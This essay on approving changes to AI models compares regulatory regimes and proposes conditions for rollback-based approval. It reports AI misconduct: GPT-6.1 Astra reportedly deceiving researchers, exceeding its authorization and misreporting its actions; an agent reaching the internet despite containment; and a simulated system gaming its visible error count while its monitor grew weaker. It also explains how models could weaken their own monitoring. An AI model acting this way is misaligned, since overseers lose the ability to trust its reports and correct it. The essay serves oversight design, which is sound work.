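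AI developers can learn more from real use than plant breeders can before taking a step they can't reverse. Millions of people can use a hosted model while the company keeps the only copy of the weights. A breeder can't test a crop in farmers' fields across a continent without handing over the plants.

### Laws and standards for AI

The EU AI Act sets the strictest requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Before selling such a system, the provider must put it through a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the law's requirements. *Article 43*, as published by the European Commission in May 2026, requires a new assessment after any "substantial modification".

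The European Commission's *Recital 128* describes an exception for systems that keep learning after they go on sale. Changes that result from this learning don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and the original assessment covered them.

Suppose a hiring program adjusts itself each month to new applications. It needs no new assessment if the adjustments stay within limits that the provider specified and an earlier assessment covered. If the provider then offers the program for deciding which employees to dismiss, it needs a new assessment because its intended purpose has changed, even though the provider could withdraw the new use the next day. As with the FDA's plans, permission depends on scope and prior testing.

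Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models have separate obligations, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers them a way to show that they comply. According to the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page on Kris Yotam's wiki, companies that sign the code must have independent outsiders evaluate their models. A company can claim an exemption if it can't find a qualified evaluator, or if its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the code.

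A company judges similarity by comparing the two models' benchmark results and other characteristics, such as architecture. Usually only a model's developer has enough information to do this, so the exemption mostly helps companies that release a series of related models. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* on artificialintelligenceact.eu adds that developers whose models qualify as "similarly safe or safer" may also be excused from publishing summaries of their safety work.

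It is reasonable to repeat less work when a new model is similar to an earlier one, but judgments of similarity depend heavily on the benchmarks. The sycophantic GPT-4o update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, so anyone using those tests to compare it with its predecessor could easily have judged it just as safe.

Only the Australian Government's technical standard for AI in government agencies makes rollback a central requirement. Under its *Statement 36*, agencies should plan how to release and reverse updates without corrupting data. They should test a new version before directing users to it and continue to monitor it afterward. If a failure is one the agency has defined in advance as critical, software should automatically restore the last stable version. For any other failure, a person should analyze the problem and decide what to do.

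The agency has to define "stable" carefully, because a version can run without errors for months while giving sycophantic answers. The standard automates the return to an old version, but it doesn't exempt reversible updates from the agency's usual checks.

### Comparing the criteria

The table shows how each system uses scope, risk, containment and the ability to undo a change.

| System | Scope | Risk | Containment | Ability to undo |
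|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA change plans | Listed changes within the device's intended use | Each change must meet preset test criteria | Not a criterion | An example question about monitoring |
| US nuclear rule, 10 CFR 50.59 | Changes, tests and experiments at a licensed plant | No more than a minimal increase, and no new type of accident | Design limits for barriers around radioactive material | Not a criterion |
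| EU directive on deliberate release | Each organism and its planned release | Case-by-case assessment | Determines whether the directive applies | Part of the reason for caution |
| EU AI Act, Article 43(4) | Changes determined in advance | Covered by the original assessment | Not a criterion | Not a criterion |
| "Similarly safe" models under the EU code | Models similar to one that already complies | Comparable benchmark results | Not a criterion | Not a criterion |
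| Australian standard | AI services that agencies deploy | Tests before release and predefined critical failures | Not a criterion | Required, but no substitute for checks |

These systems give some support for requiring review of irreversible steps, which is close to the EU's reasoning about modified organisms, but almost none for letting a change skip review because it can be undone. When they allow a change without fresh review, its scope has usually been limited or its effects tested first.

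Patients and job applicants can suffer serious harm before anyone restores the old version, which helps explain why these rules rely so little on reversibility. A supporter of the proposal could argue instead that most of the rules come from fields where reversing a change is slow and expensive. That is a fair point about reactors, but it doesn't explain the rules for medical software or learning systems, which engineers can often restore quickly.

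That explanation doesn't apply to changes that never reach anyone outside the company. A device manufacturer can retrain a model in its laboratory as often as it likes, and needs the FDA's permission only to put the result on a marketed device. So the comparison gives no reason to review every sandbox experiment, as long as the sandbox contains the experiment's effects.

The other systems' criteria are hard to apply to general-purpose models because most of them assume that the product has a known purpose. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the European policy research center CERRE, points out that the intended purpose and risk category of general-purpose and agentic systems can be harder to determine. If a chat model's purpose is to answer questions, almost any change to it falls within its intended use. A plan could require good results on tax questions and still miss that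 the same training run made the model's medical advice worse.

The nuclear criteria have a similar problem because they depend on a report that lists the possible accidents, and nobody has a comparably complete list for a general-purpose model. Before July 2026, few developers would have listed a break-in at Hugging Face as a possible accident in a safety test. Limiting increases in risk also requires a reliable baseline, and few exist apart from Anthropic's count of unauthorized access in its test runs.

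CERRE notes that third parties may modify a system or apply it in a new area, which can move it into a higher risk category. For example, after the developer has approved the tax model, a customer might connect it to software that files returns. The developer has changed nothing, so it has nothing to roll back, although it could cut off the customer's access.

Reversibility has the advantage that an engineer can test whether a checkpoint restores the old model without knowing everything people will use the model for. But the test doesn't measure how much harm the changed model could do before a rollback, which most of the other systems try to limit.

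A developer can partly get around this by writing its rule for one product rather than a whole general-purpose model. The tax service has a narrow enough purpose for a plan like those the FDA accepts. The plan could allow fine-tuning on approved data, require each version to answer tax questions at least as well as the original, and include a fixed set of medical and safety questions to catch side effects. Such a plan would be much harder to write for the general chat model beneath the tax service, because the model's developer can't list everything customers will ask it to do.

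## Conditions for a workable approval rule

A company can base advance approval on reversibility if it also limits what can happen before a rollback. Six conditions would prevent most of the failures described so far:

1. The company has saved the complete earlier state and rehearsed restoring it.
2. A cap limits how many people and systems the change can affect, and for how long.
3. Monitoring would reveal a fault before the deadline for reversal.
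4. The company could tolerate the worst loss possible in that time.
5. A named person or an automatic trigger can order the rollback.
6. The approval lapses once other people or systems depend on the change.

A change that meets all six can take effect without individual review. If it fails any of them, a person decides.

### Why each condition matters

A backup may turn out to be incomplete when someone needs it. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) recommends treating rollback as a tested procedure. The recovery package might hold the earlier configuration, the versions of connected tools, the routing settings and the steps for converting saved memories back. Engineers can rehearse a rollback by making the change in a sandbox, undoing it and comparing the result with the original. The rehearsal also shows how long restoration takes.

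The cap on exposure protects against faults that nobody thought to test for. A company can limit the new version's share of requests, which tools it may use, how often it may use them, and how long it runs. A small share of requests may be enough of a limit for an agent that only summarizes documents. For an agent that can alter records, Lonkar suggests requiring approval for its actions or running it in shadow mode, where it works alongside the current version without affecting anything.

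Monitoring has to reveal a fault early enough for the company to act on it:

time to detect + time to decide + time to restore < deadline for reversal

Suppose the company deletes old checkpoints after 30 days and needs one day to decide on a rollback and another to carry it out. The company then has to notice a fault within 28 days. A change fails this condition if it makes the tax model recommend a deduction that doesn't exist and nobody notices until the tax office rejects customers' returns in the spring.

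Engineers can measure detection by testing their monitoring on deliberately flawed versions of the model and counting how many it catches in time. In the two-month example, a company facing a monthly loss of 8 had to notice at least seven of every eight bad changes. To show this with 95% confidence, its monitoring would have to catch all 23 of 23 planted faults. Real faults may be subtler than planted ones, so even a perfect score is only moderately reassuring.

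The company should judge the worst loss rather than the average one, because nobody has checked whether this particular change is a bad one. If 1,000 customers use a new version of the tax model for a day, and wrong advice could cost each at most $300, the company could repay the whole $300,000. But a general chat model might give an answer that contributes to somebody's death. A smaller cap would make that loss less likely but no easier to repair.

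Somebody must also have the authority to order a rollback, or the change stays in effect while staff work out whom to ask. OpenAI has automatic triggers for some of its research. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, says that training work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI's training guidelines also call for an automatic pause if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time. This is a good default because it pauses a bad run even if the person on call is asleep.

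Advance approval should expire because a change gets harder to roll back as people build on it. The company could set a limit of 14 days, or less if another team starts using the new version sooner. It would then either roll back the change or have a person review it as a permanent one, keeping the old checkpoint until that decision.

Postponing review for two weeks should reduce the work, because most experiments probably won't last that long. If agents make 1,000 changes and the company wants to keep 50, people review only those 50, and they have two weeks of results to look at.

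### Lonkar's test before adoption

A change could meet all six conditions and still make the model slightly worse. Lonkar's proposed rule, Evidence-Governed Evolution, also requires evidence of improvement. It covers changes an AI agent makes to its own prompts, memory, tools or workflows. Lonkar thinks that, with extra controls, the same principles could apply to changes to weights.

The agent freezes the proposed change so it can't adjust the change during the test. A separate process then tests the change on cases that weren't used to develop it. If the agent sees the results and revises the change, the revised version needs new test cases, because the agent could otherwise tune its proposals to the test.

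To pass, a change must improve performance on at least one main goal by a minimum amount compared with the current version. It must also keep every protected ability within a set margin of a fixed reference version. The company chooses these limits before it sees any results. A high score can't make up for breaking certain requirements, such as restrictions on data access. A change that passes goes into a small trial deployment and becomes permanent only if it meets further criteria there.

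An AI model may do the scoring, and it may overrate a new version, perhaps because it likes the style. Lonkar therefore compares the AI judge with a more trustworthy procedure, such as blinded human graders, on a separate sample. The rule uses a cautious estimate of the gain:

cautious gain = measured gain − sampling margin − (measured bias + margin for the bias)

Suppose the judge's scores show a gain of 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the minimum for approval is 0.05. With 20,000 cases in each sample and two measures to test, the sampling margin is about 0.022 for the first proposed change and about 0.044 for the bias. If the judge's scores overstate the gain by 0.05, subtracting that bias and both margins leaves a cautious gain of 0.084, so the change passes. If they overstate it by 0.10, the cautious gain is 0.034 and the change fails.

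Both margins widen with each new proposal, because otherwise an agent could keep proposing changes until a bad one passed by luck. Lonkar proves that the chance of ever accepting a change that breaks the limits stays below a chosen level, such as 5%, if the samples are representative and the other assumptions hold.

Lonkar tested the rule in a simulation of 3,000 campaigns with ten proposed changes each. Each change was equally likely to be beneficial, with a true effect of +0.25, or harmful, with a true effect of −0.10. When the judge overrated changes by 0.25, a rule that ignored this bias accepted at least one harmful change in 2,997 campaigns, while Lonkar's rule accepted none.

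The result is less surprising given that a bias of 0.25 makes a harmful change appear to have an effect of +0.15, well above the minimum of 0.05. The naive rule probably failed in every campaign that contained a harmful change, since about three campaigns in 3,000 would contain none by chance. At biases of 0 and 0.10, the rule approved no harmful changes.

Lonkar's rule also failed in a test designed to break its assumptions. The judge overrated changes by 0.25 in the real test but by only 0.05 in the sample used to measure its bias, and as a result the rule accepted harmful changes in all 3,000 campaigns. A company could make the same mistake if it measured its judge's bias on easy tax questions and then used the judge on hard ones.

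The simulation involved no real agent, so it doesn't show whether the rule is practical. The amount of grading required makes that seriously doubtful. Lonkar calculates how many cases would be enough to reliably pass a change that beats its threshold by 0.1 when there are three measures to test. For the hundredth proposal, the figure is about 232,000 cases per measure, including about 186,000 to check the judge. If people graded those 186,000 at one a minute, the work would take more than 3,000 hours per measure, far longer than reviewing the change by hand. The method makes much more sense where software can check answers.

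### Freezing the weights

Another design makes changes easier to inspect and undo by restricting what an agent may alter. In *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, Akhtyamov (2026) proposes keeping a model's weights fixed and letting agents change only the harness, which here means the model's instructions, its rules for using tools and the way it combines standard steps. A reviewer can read a harness edit line by line, and an engineer can undo it by restoring the old version.

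A saved checkpoint provides a way to roll back a weight update, so Akhtyamov's claim that these updates don't naturally come with one is too strong. The better argument for fixed weights is that nobody can tell what a change to billions of numbers does by reading it.

Akhtyamov tested the design on a simulated bank system that screens customers for compliance risks. The rules for flagging a customer changed partway through, so the system had to adapt. A gate admitted an edit only if it significantly reduced errors on past cases and made no more than 0.5% of the previously correct answers wrong. Over 90 runs, the gate admitted 144 of 7,449 proposed edits, and none of those 144 increased errors on cases held back for checking.

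Without the gate, the system adopted any edit that reduced the errors people could see, including 309 harmful ones. In the simulation, analysts checked every flagged customer but only 5% of those the system cleared, so they saw the false alarms but not most of the missed cases. The easiest way to reduce visible errors was therefore to flag fewer people. In 49 of the 90 runs, the system ended up missing more than 10% of the cases it should have flagged. An engineer could have undone any of the harmful edits in a minute, but would have seen no reason to do so from the visible errors.

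The gate rejected every edit when it used past cases labeled under the old rules, so a person first had to write the new rule in a form that software could apply. In the hardest setting, it blocked the correct repair in half the runs. Both the agent and the source of the edits were simple programs rather than language models, and the set of possible repairs always included the right one.

With fixed weights, the tax company would have to give up the fine-tuning run and rely on prompts and tools. Akhtyamov accepts that a system restricted this way can learn only what instructions and standard steps can express.

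### Matching the evidence to the change

A company could instead allow many kinds of change but require more evidence for some than for others. Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, do this for AI systems that run statistical tests, such as whether a generic drug delivers the same dose as the original. They want to limit false positives, such as declaring two drugs equivalent when they aren't.

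The evidence a change owes depends on what it alters:

- If the system still follows one of a fixed set of approved methods, the change needs no new tests. The developer has already tested the worst case, in which the system reports a positive whenever any approved method would.
- If the change goes beyond those methods, the new version must pass on freshly simulated data where the right answer is known.
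- If the change makes the system use a new kind of input, the developer must also add simulated scenarios in which that input varies.

Under these rules, a developer can swap the underlying language model without fresh tests, as long as the approved methods stay the same. Without such limits, a swap can be dangerous. Sun and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which replacing Claude Sonnet 3.5 with the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5 raised a system's false positive rate from 8.2% to 78%. Engineers could reverse such a swap within minutes, but by then the system might have approved several drugs.

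Sun and colleagues also warn that small chances of approving a bad update add up over many updates, just as small chances of irreversibility do. Their method makes the test stricter with each update to account for this. In their main examples, this keeps the chance of ever deploying a version that breaks the limit at or below 0.5%, however many updates anyone proposes.

In an experiment with 20 runs for each method of approval, Claude Sonnet 5.5 proposed ten updates in a row to each of two systems, a drug system and one that decided whether to launch new app features. The target false positive rate was 5%. Without validation, rates reached 9.8% for the drug system and 18.3% for the app system, but with validation they stayed at or below 4.5%. The validated systems kept 82% and 96% of the ability to detect real effects that the best permissible updates would have given.

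The results are impressive, but the method needs simulated cases with known answers. A developer can simulate a drug trial far more easily than all the medical questions people might ask a chat model. Like the regulators described earlier, the three designs base approval on a change's scope or test results, never on reversibility alone.

### OpenAI's case-by-case reviews

OpenAI is moving toward human review of its most important training runs, even though it can keep a checkpoint to roll back to. In September 2026 it published guidelines for safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as reasoned arguments that deploying a system in a particular setting would be safe enough. OpenAI applies the idea to training, before anyone has decided to deploy the model. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new abilities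 make models hard to analyze as rigorously as aircraft or reactors.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes how a training run is reviewed. The training team has to explain how it will keep the model's behavior aligned and how it will contain and monitor the model. A member of another team then looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk independently and writes a dissent report, to which the training team must respond. Finally, senior leaders, including the head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and each of them can veto the run.

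When reviewers are fallible, giving each one a veto stops many more flawed runs than requiring a majority to object. If three independent reviewers each have a 40% chance of spotting a serious flaw, at least one will spot it 78% of the time, but a majority will spot it only 35% of the time. Reviewers who read the same document tend to miss the same things, however, which is a good reason to commission a dissent report. Vetoes also stop more runs that would have been harmless.

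OpenAI wants a plan ready for pausing all affected runs if a new problem undermines a safety case. It needed one on September 20, when an agent reached the internet despite a safety case that assumed it couldn't. According to 卜, OpenAI was still putting its guidelines into practice when it published them.

OpenAI reviews a model again before staff use it and before release. An internal advisory group makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework*, a board committee oversees these decisions. A model with "High" capability needs sufficient safeguards before deployment. One with "Critical" capability also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

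One of these reviews stopped GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. *OpenAI scraps launch of latest model over security concerns* (Ha, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on alignment evaluations. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it was less lazy but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorization and for telling users what it had done. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) adds that OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October, and that the model had reportedly tried to deceive researchers during internal tests.

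Lonkar's rule could have led to the same verdict, because it doesn't let an improvement in one area make up for too large a loss in a protected one. A rule based only on reversibility would have allowed the launch, since OpenAI could have switched customers back to GPT-6 Astra. But a model that exceeds its authority might delete a customer's files or send messages in the customer's name, and switching models would not undo that.

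This kind of review suits a small number of important decisions. Senior executives can't study a dissent report for every adapter that a research agent trains, so OpenAI would still need some form of advance approval for routine changes.

### Applying the conditions to eight changes

The table applies the six conditions to changes that the tax company's research agent might propose.

| Change | Verdict | Deciding condition |
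|---|---|---|
| Train an adapter in a sandbox on approved data | Advance approval | Exposure: nobody uses the result outside the sandbox |
| Edit the tax service's prompt for 1% of customers for one day | Advance approval | Worst loss: the company could repay anyone who received bad advice |
| Make the same edit to the general chat model for all users | Case-by-case review | Worst loss: the edit could lead to dangerous medical advice |
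| Give staff a newly fine-tuned model | Case-by-case review | Dependence: its code and data soon become part of other work |
| Release the new model to all customers as a hosted service | Case-by-case review | Exposure: no cap on the number of people affected |
| Train a successor on the model's outputs | Case-by-case review | Detection: an inherited fault may stay hidden until after the deadline |
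| Let the model edit its own monitoring | Case-by-case review | Rollback order: the edit could disable the alert that would trigger it |
| Publish the tax model's weights | Case-by-case review | Restoration: the company can't remove other people's copies |

The sandboxed adapter qualifies for advance approval only if the agent can't reach outside systems or overwrite the original weights. The prompt edit would need review if the company wanted to keep it after the first day.

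Applied strictly, the conditions would also require a reviewer to check the tiny tutorial model, because nobody could recall its weights. The rule could reasonably exempt an irreversible change if even its worst permanent loss would be trivial.

Whether the rule works also depends on who classifies each change, because an agent that labels its own requests could describe a risky change as routine. The combined effect of small changes matters too, since 50 edits that each pass alone could together produce a model that nobody would have approved.

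### Training a successor on a model's outputs

Suppose the agent wants to train the next tax model on 50,000 answers written by the current one. The company can easily restore the successor's earlier weights if it keeps a checkpoint from before the run. But experiments on subliminal learning showed that a model can pass on a trait through data that shows no sign of it. The company may not notice the trait until the successor has written training data of its own.

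Human review doesn't fully solve this, because a person who reads the 50,000 answers won't see a hidden trait either. The reviewer can help more by checking which model wrote the data, whether anyone has since found a fault in that model, and where the successor will go next.

The company also needs records that let it trace a model's effects later. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants to be able to identify every time a misaligned model was used in later work, including to generate data or grade answers, so that it can remove the effects if necessary.

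Grading is especially hard to undo. A company can delete answers that a flawed model wrote, but deleting the scores it gave doesn't remove their effect on the successor's weights. Suppose a flawed model starts grading on day three of a ten-day training run, and someone discovers the fault at the end of day nine. The company has to return to the checkpoint from the end of day two and repeat seven days of training. If the successor has graded answers for a third model, that model may need retraining too.

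A sensible compromise is to let agents train small successors in a sandbox without individual review, provided they delete the successors' outputs after testing. A person would have to approve a successor before staff use it, or before it writes data for another model or grades that model's answers. To keep the reviews manageable, reviewers could approve each source model once for stated uses instead of examining every dataset it writes. They would have to withdraw that approval if anyone found a fault in the model.

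### Letting a model edit its own monitoring

A change to monitoring software can be trivial to reverse. An engineer who has saved the old alert settings can restore them in a minute. But if the change stops the software from reporting the model's misbehavior, engineers may not know to restore them, and exposure to that misbehavior could last indefinitely.

A model could weaken its own monitor without intending to. Akhtyamov's simulated bank system loosened its own screening because people saw its false alarms but few of its missed cases. AI developers have a similar problem, since staff see every false alarm they investigate but not the misbehavior the monitor misses. A model told to make its monitor more accurate could honestly report fewer errors after making it much less sensitive.

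A model can also weaken monitoring without editing the monitor. Lonkar warns that an agent may alter the evidence for later evaluations by changing its prompt or the format of its answers. The company should therefore repeat the test with planted faults after any substantial change to a model.

A complete ban on AI help would sacrifice useful work, because capable models are good at finding gaps in monitoring. A safer arrangement lets the model propose an edit but keeps the old monitor running and able to halt the model. Engineers then run both monitors on the same records, including some with planted misbehavior, and compare what each one catches. A person decides whether to replace the old monitor.

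The company could give advance approval to edits that only add alerts, since every existing alert would still work. Sun and colleagues similarly show that an updated test can't have a higher false positive rate than a trusted test if it gives positive results only where the trusted test does. But Anthropic's staff already review only a tiny share of the transcripts that its software flags, so a large number of new alerts could keep them from reviewing a serious case. The approval should therefore limit how many alerts an edit may add, and exclude any edit that changes how the software ranks them.
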